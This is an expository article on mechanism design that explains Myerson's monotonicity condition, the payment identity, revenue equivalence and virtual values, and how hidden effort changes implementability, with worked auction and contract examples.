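# Which allocation rules can be implemented: Myerson's monotonicity condition, and what changes when the agent's action is hidden

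## The design problem and its terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules for people who know something the rule-maker does not and will use it for their own benefit, as in auctions, procurement tenders, income taxes and employment contracts. An allocation rule specifies what each kind of person receives or does. It is implementable if some set of payments makes honesty each person's best choice. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, showed that when a single number captures what a person privately knows, the implementable rules are exactly the monotone ones. Roughly, this means that a buyer who values the good more never gets less of it. When the person also does something the rule-maker cannot see, such as working hard or slacking off, monotonicity is still necessary but no longer enough, as Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2021) proved in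 *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*.

### One seller, one buyer

In the simplest case, a seller has one object and one potential buyer. The object is worth nothing to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which.

Suppose the seller asks the buyer to report a value and promises to charge half of it. An honest buyer would pay $10 if the value is $20 and $50 if it is $100. But a buyer with a value of $100 who reports $20 pays only $10 and gains $90, compared with $50 from reporting honestly. The seller should therefore expect a report of $20 every time.

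These numbers simplify an example from Myerson's Nobel prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). In the full example, the seller's value for the object is also private, and is either $0 or $80. All four combinations of buyer and seller values are equally likely, and a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values. A seller with a value of $0 expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming a value of $80. Both sides therefore have a reason to lie, so the plan fails even though it looks fair.

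In the one-sided case, the seller can remove the incentive to lie by changing the payments. One way is to charge $20 whatever the buyer reports, so that the report has no effect. Another is to offer different terms for different reports. A buyer who reports $100 gets the object for certain and pays $60, while a buyer who reports $20 gets it with probability one half and pays $20 only if they get it. A buyer with a value of $100 gains $40 by being honest and an average of $40 by lying, since lying gives an even chance of gaining $80. The usual convention is that an indifferent agent does what the designer wants, so this buyer is honest. A buyer with a value of $20 breaks even by being honest and would lose $40 by claiming $100.

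### The definitions

The buyer's *type* is the buyer's private information, here a single number, the value v. The *allocation rule* x maps the reported type to what the buyer receives, in this case the probability of getting the object. The *payment rule* t maps the reported type to the buyer's average payment. In the discriminating scheme, x(20) = 1/2 and x(100) = 1, while t(20) = 10 and t(100) = 60. The seller announces both functions in advance and sticks to them.

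A buyer whose true value is v and who reports s then has the expected utility

v·x(s) − t(s).

This formula rests on two assumptions, both of which Myerson makes. The first is that utility is *quasi-linear*, meaning that it equals the value of what the buyer gets minus the payment, so a dollar counts the same for every type. The second is that the buyer is *risk neutral*, caring only about averages, so a 50% chance of getting an object worth $100 is as good as $50 in hand. A buyer who dreaded missing out would accept the certain option at a price somewhat above $60, which would change the calculation above. Under these assumptions, only two numbers per report matter to the buyer, x and t, however elaborate the scheme. The same is true in an auction with many bidders, except that x and t are then averages over what the rivals might report.

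*Voluntary participation* means that the seller cannot force anyone to take part. A buyer who stays away gets nothing and pays nothing, so an honest buyer of every type must do at least that well:

v·x(v) − t(v) ≥ 0.

The pair (x, t) is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by reporting another:

v·x(v) − t(v) ≥ v·x(s) − t(s) for every true value v and every report s.

With two types this comes to two inequalities. In Myerson's model the value can lie anywhere in an interval, so there are infinitely many. When there is only one buyer, none of the inequalities depends on the probabilities that the seller attaches to the values. Those probabilities do affect which of the workable rules earns the seller the most.

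An allocation rule x is *implementable* if at least one payment rule t makes the pair (x, t) incentive compatible. Implementability is therefore a property of x alone, while incentive compatibility also depends on t. For example, the rule "always hand over the object" is not incentive compatible when the price is half the reported value, but it is when the price is a flat $20, so the rule is implementable. Showing that a rule is not implementable is harder because it requires ruling out every possible payment rule, so a test that depends only on x, such as monotonicity, is useful. Participation is a separate and easier matter. Cutting the payment by the same amount for every report doesn't change how the reports compare, so a seller can always make an incentive-compatible scheme attractive enough to join by accepting less revenue.

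### Why only direct reports need studying

Sellers usually post prices, haggle, or hold auctions rather than ask people to state their values, and a designer could invent any number of other procedures. The *revelation principle* lets the designer consider only *direct mechanisms*, in which people report their types. For any equilibrium of any procedure, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and every type gets the same result as in the original.

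An auction illustrates the argument. Two bidders each submit a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Vickrey showed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that in equilibrium each bidder bids half their value. Now suppose the bidders instead report their values, and the seller enters a bid of half the reported value for each of them. If a bidder with a value of 0.8 reports it honestly, the seller enters a bid of 0.4, the same as before. If the bidder reports 0.6, the seller enters a bid of 0.3. The bidder could have bid 0.3 in the original auction and would have done no better than with 0.4, so reporting 0.6 is no better than reporting honestly.

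This argument also holds outside auctions. Suppose type v sends the message m(v) in the equilibrium of some procedure. Define a new procedure in which reporting v leads to the outcome that m(v) led to in the original. Type v weakly preferred m(v) to every other message, including the message m(s) that another type s would send, so type v also weakly prefers reporting v to reporting s. In Myerson's phrase, a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller in the new procedure could already have gained by "lying to himself" in the original.

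It follows that if no direct mechanism with honest reports produces a given allocation, no other mechanism will either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, notes that this result leaves open the problem of multiple equilibria: a mechanism may have a good equilibrium and also a worse one that people end up playing. Economists do not offer direct mechanisms as descriptions of real institutions, but a seller who has found a good one can usually translate it into something more familiar. The discriminating scheme above, for example, amounts to a *menu* with two options, a 50% chance of getting the good for an average payment of $10 or the certainty of getting it for $60, and the buyer's report is a choice between them.

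### The supplier version

The same theory applies when the designer, then usually called the principal, buys from the agent. The agent's type is a cost c per unit of effort, x(c) is the amount of effort the rule assigns to an agent who reports c, and t(c) is the payment the agent receives. Honest reporting gives the agent t(c) − c·x(c). In an early application, *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator who makes a monopolist's prices and subsidies depend on the cost it reports.

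In the supplier version, the cost c corresponds to −v, the negative of the buyer's value, because a higher cost makes a supplier less willing to trade. A rule is *monotone* in this version if a supplier with a lower cost is never assigned less work. The hidden-action results all use the supplier version.

Suppose a job can take 0, 1, 3 or 10 units of effort, the agent's cost per unit is either $1 or $4, and the principal can see how much work the agent does. The principal wants 10 units from the low-cost agent and 1 unit from the high-cost agent. If the principal pays each agent the cost they claim, the payments are $10 and $4. But the low-cost agent can then claim a cost of $4 per unit, do one unit of work, collect $4 and keep $3. To prevent this, the principal has to pay at least $13 for the 10 units. The $3 above cost is an *information rent*, a surplus the agent keeps only because the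 principal does not know the agent's cost. The high-cost agent would not accept $13 for 10 units, which would cost that agent $40.

### Two things the principal may not know

The principal in the job just described could see the work, but often the principal cannot. Alon and colleagues give the example of a brand that hires an influencer to make sponsored content for a social media platform. The brand sees how the post performs but does not know how much effort went into it or what an hour of effort costs this influencer.

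The brand doesn't know the influencer's cost, which is fixed before they sign a contract. The influencer can misreport this cost but not change it. The brand also doesn't know how much effort the influencer will choose to make after signing. Myerson's lecture treats the first as a problem of honesty and the second as a problem of obedience. Economists call these problems *adverse selection* and *moral hazard* (also called *hidden action*).

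A principal, such as a brand, that cannot see the agent's action can base payments only on outcomes. A *contract* in this setting is therefore a list of payments, one for each outcome the principal can observe. A payment rule assigns such a list to each reported type. The agent's action matters because it changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

The running example of Alon and colleagues has the same four effort levels as the job above and three possible outcomes, worth $0, $10 and $30 to the principal. No effort always leads to the $0 outcome, and one unit always leads to the $10 outcome. Three units give an even chance of $10 or $30, and ten units guarantee $30. The expected rewards are therefore $0, $10, $20 and $30.

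When the brand could observe effort, $13 was enough to get 10 units from the low-cost type. Suppose it now pays $13 if the post brings in $30 and nothing otherwise. An influencer with a cost of $1 per unit who puts in all 10 units nets $3. One who puts in only 3 units collects the $13 half the time, for an average of $6.50, and nets $3.50 after $3 of effort, so slacking is more profitable. The payment has to reach $14 for the two options to be equal, at $4 each. The incentive-compatible contract that Alon and colleagues give for this example has this form. It pays $14 for the $30 outcome if the agent reports a cost of $1, and $4 for the $10 outcome if the agent reports a cost of $4. The influencer could also misreport the cost and then ignore the recommended effort. This *double deviation* causes most of the trouble with monotonicity.

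Payments in these contracts cannot be negative, a requirement called *limited liability*. Without it, hidden action would be harmless if the agent were risk-neutral and the principal knew the agent's cost. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, the agent could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the project earns, which would give the agent an incentive to choose the right effort. But the agent would have to cover the fee with their own money when the project goes badly, and many agents cannot afford that.

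### Where the ideas came from

William Vickrey's 1961 auction paper is best known for the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that a truthful bid is in the bidder's interest. In it, Vickrey also designed payments that a public marketing agency could use to get suppliers and purchasers to report their costs and values correctly. He thought the scheme too expensive to be practical, because the agency would have to pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

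James Mirrlees studied the problem in taxation, where a government would like to tax people according to their productivity but cannot observe it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996) credits his solution with two ideas that others later used. One was the single-crossing condition, which greatly simplifies such problems, and the other was an early form of the revelation principle. Several economists independently proved versions of that principle in the 1970s, and Myerson's 1981 paper applied it to auctions.

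Mirrlees also reshaped the study of hidden action in the mid-1970s by treating an agent's action as a choice of probabilities over outcomes. He showed that a common shortcut was generally invalid. Analysts had been requiring only that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, where small changes of effort make no difference, rather than that the agent choose the best action. Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983) instead finds the cheapest way to induce a given action by solving a convex programming problem, a kind of optimization with reliable methods of solution. In their model, the agent has no private type.

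In 1982, Myerson extended the revelation principle to agents who have private information and also take hidden actions. Much of the later literature still treated the two problems separately. Alon and colleagues studied them together for the case in which the private information is a single number, the agent's cost per unit of effort.

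## Testing a rule and computing its payments

Take a single buyer whose value v can be any number from 0 up to some maximum. By Myerson's theorem, an allocation rule x is implementable exactly when it is monotone, meaning that x(v) never falls as v rises. If x is monotone, the payment rules that make honesty the buyer's best choice are exactly those of the form

t(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz + t(0).

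The integral is the area under the graph of x from 0 to v, and t(0) is what a buyer with a value of zero pays. Sellers normally set t(0) to zero, and the formula without that term is called the *payment identity*. So a rule passes the test if its graph never slopes down, and its payments can be computed from areas.

### Why a falling rule fails

Suppose a seller wants to give the object for certain to a buyer who values it at $20, but only half the time to a buyer who values it at $100. Let t(v) be the payment from a buyer who reports a value of v. The $20 buyer reports truthfully only if 20 − t(20) ≥ 10 − t(100), so reporting $20 can cost at most $10 more than reporting $100. The $100 buyer reports truthfully only if 50 − t(100) ≥ 100 − t(20), so reporting $20 must cost at least $50 more. No payments satisfy both conditions, so the seller can't implement this rule.

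The general proof works the same way. Take any two values v and s, and write down that neither type gains by reporting the other:

v·x(v) − t(v) ≥ v·x(s) − t(s)

s·x(s) − t(s) ≥ s·x(v) − t(v).

Now add the two lines. Both payments appear on each side and cancel, and what is left rearranges to

(v − s)·(x(v) − x(s)) ≥ 0.

If v is larger than s, then x(v) must be at least as large as x(s). The payments cancel when the two types' incentive constraints are added, because both types face the same price list. The types differ only in how much they would pay for more of the good, and the buyer with the higher value would always pay more. So if x is lower at the higher value for even one pair of values, no payment rule can implement x.

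### Where the payments come from

The same two inequalities also limit the payments. Instead of adding them, solve each one for the difference between the payments. For s below v, this gives

s·(x(v) − x(s)) ≤ t(v) − t(s) ≤ v·(x(v) − x(s)).

The increase from x(s) to x(v) must cost at least s per unit, or the type-s buyer would take it too, and at most v per unit, or the type-v buyer would turn it down. As s approaches v, the two limits converge, so each small increase in the allocation is priced at the value of the type at which it occurs. For a smooth rule, this means t′(v) = v·x′(v) (Goldner 2023, *Myerson's Lemma*). Integrating by parts from 0 to v gives the payment identity.

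Many useful rules jump, so Myerson works instead with the utility of an honest buyer, U(v) = v·x(v) − t(v). In terms of U, the two inequalities become

(v − s)·x(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)·x(v).

Cut the range from 0 to v into n equal steps and apply this to each step. The total rise in utility lies between two sums of thin rectangles, one set just under the graph of x and the other just over it. Because x never falls and is a probability, the two sums differ by at most v/n. For v = $100 and a thousand steps, that is ten cents. As the steps shrink, both sums approach the area under the graph, so

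U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

The payment formula follows from t(v) = v·x(v) − U(v) and U(0) = −t(0). Because x is never negative, a buyer's utility never falls as the value rises. The seller therefore needs to check voluntary participation only for the lowest type, which will join as long as t(0) is not positive.

*Preliminary notes on auction design* (kcb, 2008) uses convex analysis to derive monotonicity and the utility formula together. If a buyer with value v reports s, their utility is v·x(s) − t(s), which is a straight line in v with slope x(s). Under an incentive-compatible scheme, an honest buyer is always on the highest of these lines. The upper edge of a family of straight lines is convex, so its slope never falls as v rises. That slope is x(v), so x is monotone, and the buyer's utility is the integral of x plus a constant.

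### Why no lie pays under these payments

We still need to show that a monotone rule with these payments makes it best for the buyer to report honestly. We set t(0) = 0 and graph x with the value on the horizontal axis. The good is worth v·x(v) to an honest buyer, which is the area of a rectangle with width v and height x(v). The part of this rectangle below the graph is the buyer's utility, and the part above it is the payment.

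Suppose the buyer reports a lower value s. Putting the payment formula for s into v·x(s) − t(s) gives

∫₀ˢ x(z) dz + (v − s)·x(s).

The liar and the honest buyer get the same area up to s. Between s and v, the liar gets a flat strip of height x(s), while the honest buyer gets the area under the graph. The graph is at least as high as the strip there, so the liar loses the area between them.

A buyer with value v who reports a higher value s gets more of the good but pays more than v per unit for the extra. The buyer's loss is the area between the graph of x and a horizontal line at height x(s), from v to s. If x never decreases, neither this area nor the corresponding one for a lower report can be negative, so no lie benefits the buyer. If x is constant between v and s, the lie leaves the buyer's payoff unchanged.

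### Three rules worked through

In an auction, the theorem applies to each bidder separately, with the rivals' bids held fixed. If the highest bidder wins and the best rival bid is $70, then x is 0 for reports below $70 and 1 for reports above it. For a report of $90, the area under the graph of x is $90 − $70 = $20, so the bidder pays $90 − $20 = $70. This is the second-highest bid, which is the price in Vickrey's auction.

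The same reasoning works for any rule under which a bidder either gets the object or doesn't. The graph jumps once from 0 to 1, and the winner pays the value at which it jumps. This *critical payment* is the lowest bid that would still have won. If the seller also sets a minimum price of $80, the jump and the payment both move to $80.

Suppose the second-highest bidder wins, and the rivals bid $40 and $70. A bid wins only if it is between $40 and $70. The rule isn't monotone, because a winner who raises the bid above $70 loses. If the seller charges the lowest winning bid, $40, a bidder with a value of $80 gains nothing by bidding honestly but gains $40 by bidding $50.

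No other price makes both bidders honest. Every winning bid must carry the same payment, because otherwise all winners would choose the bid with the lowest payment. The same is true of losing bids, so winning must cost a fixed amount more than losing. A bidder with a value of $50 is honest only if that amount is at most $50, and a bidder with a value of $80 is honest only if it is at least $80.

Applying the payment identity to this rule without checking monotonicity gives payments that look reasonable but don't make truthful bidding optimal. The winner pays $40, and the $80 bidder loses and receives $30. By bidding $50 instead, the $80 bidder would win and gain $40.

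In the third case, a single buyer gets nothing for a report below $2, a 50% chance of the object for a report from $2 up to $5, and the object for certain from $5 up. The rule is monotone. If the buyer values the object at $4, the 50% chance is worth $4 × ½ = $2 and the area under the graph up to $4 is $2 × ½ = $1, so the payment is $2 − $1 = $1. If the buyer values it at $6, the area up to $6 is $3 × ½ + $1 × 1 = $2.50, so the payment is $6 − $2.50 = $3.50.

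A shorter way to compute these payments under a step rule is to multiply each jump's height by the value at which it happens and add the results, as in the lecture notes for the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* course. Here the first half-chance costs 2 × ½ = $1, and the second costs 5 × ½ = $2.50. The table gives the buyer's utility from each possible report.

| True value | Report below $2 (gets 0, pays $0) | Report $2 to $5 (gets ½, pays $1) | Report $5 or more (gets 1, pays $3.50) |
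|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | −$0.50 | −$2.50 |
| $4 | 0 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| $6 | 0 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

Each type does best with its own option. A buyer whose value is exactly $2 or $5 is indifferent between the options on either side of the jump at that value, and this indifference determines the payments.

### Revenue equivalence

The payment identity depends only on x and the payment of the lowest type. So if two auctions give every type the same chance of winning and the lowest type the same utility, every type pays the same on average in both, and the seller earns the same on average. Myerson derived this result, the *revenue equivalence theorem*, as a corollary of his payment formula, and pointed out that it covers Vickrey's earlier finding that descending-price and ascending-price auctions earn equal revenue.

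In the earlier two-bidder auction, values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the object goes to the bidder with the higher value. A bidder with value v wins with probability v, so x(v) = v. The area under the graph of x from 0 to v is v²/2, so the average payment is v² − v²/2 = v²/2. A bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.32 on average.

In that auction, the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4 and wins 80% of the time, so the expected payment is 0.32. In a second-price auction, the same bidder also wins 80% of the time and pays the rival's value, which averages 0.4 when it is below 0.8, so the expected payment is again 0.32. Averaged over all values, each bidder pays 1/6, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/3 in either format.

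The identity can also be used to find unknown equilibrium bids. Suppose both bidders pay their bids whether they win or not. If the bidder with the higher value wins in equilibrium, a bidder with value v must pay v²/2 on average. Bidders always pay their bids, so the bid must also be v²/2. Hartline (2013) notes in *Equilibrium* that this kind of argument requires very little of the game. The game could have many rounds, and losers could pay.

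The theorem compares each type's bid only with the bids of other types, so a designer also has to check bids that no type makes. Here, no type bids more than ½, but someone could still bid 0.6. That would be a waste, since a bid of ½ already wins for certain.

Revenue equivalence depends on the assumptions behind the identity, including risk neutrality. Even under those assumptions, auctions can earn different revenues. For example, a minimum price changes who gets the object, so it changes x and the revenue.

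### When only some values are possible

The squeeze argument that determined the payments relies on types being arbitrarily close together. If the buyer's value can only be one of a few numbers, monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient, but the payments can vary within a range.

Suppose the value is $1, $3 or $7, the rule gives these types the good with probability 0, ½ and 1, and the $1 type pays nothing. The probability of ½ must then cost between 1 × ½ and 3 × ½, so the $3 type pays between $0.50 and $1.50. Going from ½ to 1 must cost between 3 × ½ and 7 × ½, so the $7 type pays between $1.50 and $3.50 more than the $3 type, and at most $5 in total. The payments of $1 and $3.50 from the three-level rule fit these ranges, but the seller could charge $1.50 and $5 instead.

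The payments that earn the most are the ones at the top of the ranges. Elkind, in *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* (2007), gives the formula. With possible values w₁ < w₂ < … and the lowest type just breaking even, type wₖ pays

wₖ·x(wₖ) − Σ (wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁)·x(wⱼ₋₁), summing over j from 2 to k.

The $7 type pays 7 − (2 × 0 + 4 × ½) = $5. The sum in parentheses is the area under a step function that stays at each type's allocation until the next possible value. The formula also gives the $60 price in the discriminating scheme with values of $20 and $100, since 100 − 80 × ½ = 60. Any price from $20 to $60 for the certain option would have kept both types honest.

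Skreta (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*, explains the range by connecting the finite and continuous cases. She fills the gaps between possible values by using the allocation of the nearest possible value below. Applying the ordinary payment identity to the filled-in rule then gives Elkind's payments. Filling the gaps another way, for example by putting the jump between $3 and $7 at $5, would give lower payments for the same allocation. So with finitely many types, two schemes with the same allocation and the same utility for the lowest type can earn different revenue.

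With finitely many types, checking honesty directly is also quick, because comparing neighbouring types is enough. If the $3 type is willing to pay to move from the $1 option to the $3 option, the $7 type is too, since the $3 option contains more of the good. So if the $7 type doesn't prefer the $3 option to its own, it doesn't prefer the $1 option either. With ten types, that leaves 18 inequalities to check instead of 90.

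Ties matter more in this setting because they happen with positive probability. Suppose two bidders each value the object at $20 or $100, and ties go to bidder A. If A reports $20 and B reports $100, B wins. The lowest possible value at which B would have won is $100, because a report of $20 would have tied and lost. Elkind's payment for B is therefore $100, although a second-price auction would have charged $20. B cannot gain by misreporting under either payment rule.

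Finite types can also arise when the underlying values are continuous. In Bergemann and Pesendorfer's *Information structures in optimal auctions* (2007), the seller chooses how precisely each bidder learns their own value, and does best by letting each bidder learn only which of a finite number of intervals it falls in. Those intervals are then the bidder's types. Elkind credits Bergemann and Pesendorfer with being the first to solve for the optimal auction with finitely many types, which they did under a regularity condition on the distributions.

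### Every rival bid, or the average

With several bidders, honesty can be best in two senses. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy* incentive compatible if honesty is each bidder's best choice whatever the rivals report. It is *Bayesian* incentive compatible if honesty is each bidder's best choice on average, given the probabilities of the rivals' values and assuming the rivals are honest.

For dominant strategies, monotonicity means that a bidder's chance of winning never falls as their own report rises, whatever the rivals bid. For the Bayesian version, it means only that this chance, averaged over rival bids, never falls. The payment identity holds in both cases, with x and t taken at fixed rival bids for dominant strategies and averaged over rival bids for the Bayesian version.

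The dominant-strategy test is stricter. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two bidders who each have a high or a low value with equal probability. If both report the same value, each gets the object with probability ½. If the reports differ, each gets it with probability ¼, and the seller keeps it with probability ½.

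On average, a bidder wins with probability ⅜ after either report, so the rule passes the Bayesian test. But against a low rival, raising the report from low to high cuts the chance of winning from ½ to ¼, so the rule fails the dominant-strategy test. Suppose the two possible values are $20 and $100, and both bidders pay $7.50 whatever they report. A bidder with a value of $100 who doesn't know the rival's value has no reason to lie. If that bidder learns that the rival's value is $20, reporting $20 instead of $100 raises the chance of winning from ¼ to ½, a gain of $25.

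Some rules fail both tests. If the second-highest of three bidders wins and values are uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v wins with probability 2v(1 − v). This probability rises to 0.5 at v = 0.5 and then falls, reaching 0.18 at v = 0.9.

In the standard auction with independent private values, a seller who wants dominant strategies gives up nothing on average. Manelli and Vincent proved in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* that for any Bayesian mechanism there is a dominant-strategy mechanism in which each type has the same average chance of trading and the same average payment. Gershkov and colleagues extended the result beyond auctions, to any choice among a finite number of alternatives when types are independent single numbers and utility is linear. Their version preserves each type's average utility and the expected total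 surplus.

The proof starts with all the rules that have the required averages and picks the one whose probabilities have the smallest average square, which is roughly the most even one. Suppose a bidder's chance of winning under this rule fell as their own bid rose, at some combination of rival bids. Since their average chance doesn't fall, their chance would have to rise at some other combination. Mixing the two allocations slightly in both places would keep all the averages and make the probabilities more even, which contradicts the choice of rule. In the two-type example, this procedure gives each bidder the object with probability ⅜ in every case.

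The new rule may still give the object to different bidders in particular cases, so it can't replace the original for someone who cares about more than averages. Gershkov and colleagues also show that the equivalence generally fails if values are correlated or depend on other bidders' information, if types have several dimensions, or if utility isn't linear.

The Bayesian test relies on independent values because it treats x(s) as the chance of winning after reporting s, whatever the bidder's true value. If values are correlated, a bidder's own value changes their beliefs about the rivals, so two types making the same report can expect different chances of winning.

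Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value the object at $10 or $100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each mixed case has probability 1/6. The seller always sells to a bidder with the highest report, at the reported value. A bidder who reports $10 must also accept a side bet, which pays the bidder $15 if the other bidder reports $10 and costs the bidder $30 if the other reports $100.

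For an honest $10 bidder, the other bidder's value is low with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth zero on average. For a $100 bidder who lies, the other bidder's value is high with probability 2/3, so the bet loses $15 on average. This loss exactly cancels the expected gain from lying. The liar has a 1/3 chance of facing a low bidder, then a 1/2 chance of winning the tie and making a $90 profit, so the expected gain is 1/3 × 1/2 × $90 = $15.

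The seller collects $70 on average, the object's full value to the bidders. A second-price auction gives the object to the same people and leaves the $10 type with no surplus, but it collects only $40 on average. If the values were independent, the $100 type would have to keep some surplus, because reporting $10 would always give it some chance of buying the object for less than $100. The dominant-strategy test doesn't use probabilities, so it applies whether or not values are correlated.

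### The 1981 statement and the textbook one

Courses now usually teach "Myerson's Lemma" in the form that Goldner gives. An allocation rule is implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it is monotone for every combination of rival bids. If a bidder who bids zero pays zero, the payments are unique and given by an explicit formula.

Lemma 2 in Myerson's 1981 paper is the Bayesian version, in which a bidder's probability of winning, averaged over the rivals' values, must not fall as the bidder's own value rises. The lemma also covers a complete mechanism, including payments, rather than an allocation rule alone. Myerson calls a mechanism feasible if bidders are willing to take part, nobody gains by lying, and the seller never hands out more than one object. The lemma gives four conditions for this: the average probability of winning never falls, a bidder's utility is the area under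 that probability plus a constant, the lowest type does not lose by taking part, and the probabilities of winning add up to at most one.

Myerson's model is also more general than the textbook one because it lets a bidder's valuation shift by a set amount when they learn another bidder's information. For example, a rival's estimate might suggest that a painting is or isn't an old master.

Still, the textbook version follows easily from the paper. The lemma fixes only a bidder's average payment over the rivals' possible bids. Myerson chose payments that apply the area formula separately to each combination of rival bids. His optimal rule, which compares bidders by a corrected version of their values called the virtual value, is also monotone for each combination. When valuations don't depend on others' information, the optimal auction is therefore incentive compatible in dominant strategies.

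Myerson noted that the payment formula doesn't include the probabilities of the values, so a seller who estimates them badly would still receive truthful bids, though the auction wouldn't be the most profitable one. He warned that bids may not be truthful if the seller misjudges how valuations respond to others' information.

### The supplier's payments

In the supplier version, too, the implementable rules are exactly the monotone ones, but the area is measured from the other end. The agent who is hardest to persuade is the one with the highest possible cost, C, so the area runs from c up to C. If that agent just breaks even, the payments are

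t(c) = c·x(c) + ∫ from c to C of x(z) dz.

The agent receives the cost of the work plus an information rent equal to the area under the effort graph above the agent's own cost. Suppose costs go up to $5 per unit, and the principal asks for 10 units if the cost is below $2, 1 unit if it is between $2 and $4, and none if it is above $4. An agent with a cost of $1 receives 10 + (10 × 1 + 1 × 2) = $22. Paying for each unit at the highest cost at which the principal still asks for it gives the same total, $4 for the first unit plus $2 for each of the other nine. An agent with a cost of $3 receives $4 for one unit.

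The earlier job, where each unit costs the agent $1 or $4, is the finite version. If the high-cost agent gets $4 for a single unit, any payment from $13 to $40 for the low-cost agent's 10 units keeps both types honest. Here the principal pays the agent, so the principal's best choice is $13.

### Common mistakes

Most errors in applying the test come from a few sources.

- Requiring x to rise strictly. A rule that ignores the reports, such as a free lottery, is monotone and implementable. The condition only excludes falls.
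- Comparing bidders with each other. Monotonicity concerns one bidder's different reports. Suppose the seller adds $20 to bidder A's bid before picking the highest. Then A wins with $50 against B's $60, which looks like a violation. But raising a bid never hurts either bidder, so the rule passes. A pays $40, the lowest bid that would have won. Myerson's optimal auction also sometimes sells to a bidder whose value isn't the highest.
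- Charging the threshold price for the whole quantity. This is right only if a bidder gets everything or nothing. Goldner's examples of one-number settings include search advertising, where a bidder's value is a fixed amount per click and better slots get more clicks. Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks and the next one 80, the rivals bid $3 and $1 per click, and an advertiser values a click at $5. If each slot costs the next bid down for every click, the top slot earns the advertiser 100 × (5 − 3) = $200, while bidding $2 earns 80 × (5 − 1) = $320 from the lower slot. The correct payment for the top slot is 80 × 1 + 20 × 3 = $140, which leaves $360.
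- Starting the area at zero when no buyer has a value of zero. If values run from $20 to $100 and every buyer gets the object, an area measured from zero gives a price of zero. Measured from $20, with the lowest type breaking even, it gives a price of $20.
- Reading t as the price that a winner pays. It is an average. In the three-level rule, the buyer can pay $1 for the 50% chance, or $2 only on getting the object. Elkind points out that if an auction breaks ties at random and collects t regardless, a bidder can lose the coin toss and still owe money. Elkind avoids this by always breaking ties in favour of the same bidder, while admitting that this is unfair.
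- Using the test on an agent who has several private numbers. A buyer with separate values for two goods can pass the test for each good and still have a profitable lie that misstates both values together.

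## Finding the best rule among the monotone ones

A seller looking for the rule that earns the most revenue can use the monotonicity test to shorten the search. Suppose a buyer has one of ten possible values, and the seller can offer a chance of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 of getting the good. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to assign these chances to the values, but only 286 are monotone.

A monotone rule can be treated as three upward steps of ⅓ each. Each step happens at one of the ten values or not at all, which gives it eleven options, and several steps can share the same option. There are therefore (13 × 12 × 11)/6 = 286 monotone rules. With a hundred possible values, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ rules, of which 176,851 are monotone.

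With a single buyer the search is even shorter, because the seller only has to compare ten posted prices. At the highest payments that keep the buyer honest, a step of ⅓ at value w adds w/3 to the buyer's payment whenever their value is at least w, so it earns a third of what a posted price of w would earn. A rule with three such steps therefore earns the average of three posted prices, which can't exceed the best of them.

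This shortcut fails when several bidders compete for one object, because a higher chance of winning for one leaves less for the others. It also fails when a principal buys effort and some units are worth more than others. Myerson's method covers both cases.

### Taking the payments out of the problem

The payment identity fixes each type's payment once the rule is known, so the seller can write expected revenue in terms of the rule alone. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) its density. If the lowest type just breaks even, expected revenue is

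∫ [v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz]·f(v) dv.

The inner integral is the buyer's information rent. To average it over buyers, count how often each x(z) appears. It reduces the payment of every buyer whose value is above z, and those buyers have probability 1 − F(z). The average rent is therefore ∫ (1 − F(z))·x(z) dz, which is also what integration by parts gives. Collecting the terms in x,

expected revenue = ∫ φ(v)·x(v)·f(v) dv, where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

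The function φ is the *virtual value*. If the seller raises the chance of getting the good at value v, buyers with that value will pay v per unit of added probability. But every buyer with a higher value would now gain more by claiming value v, so the seller has to charge all of them less. There are 1 − F(v) of those buyers for every f(v) buyers at v, so φ(v) equals v minus (1 − F(v))/f(v). Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, calls this an amortized analysis because it counts the revenue lost on higher values against the lower value that causes the loss.

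A posted price gives a quick check that expected revenue equals expected virtual value. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) note in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* that a price p earns p·(1 − F(p)), which changes at the rate −φ(p)·f(p) as p rises. Revenue is zero when the price is the highest possible value, so adding up the changes from there down to p shows that the revenue at p equals the total virtual value of the buyers who accept.

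A buyer's payment and virtual value are equal only on average. With values uniform on [0, 1] and a price of ½, buyers with values of 0.9 and 0.55 both pay 0.5, but their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.1. The average virtual value across all buyers who accept is 0.5.

When there are several bidders, the formula applies to each, with x averaged over the rivals' reports. The seller's expected revenue is then the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when the seller keeps the object.

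If the buyer has finitely many possible values, the density gives way to probabilities. Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, uses the version

φ(wₖ) = wₖ − (wₖ₊₁ − wₖ)·(probability of a value above wₖ)/(probability of wₖ).

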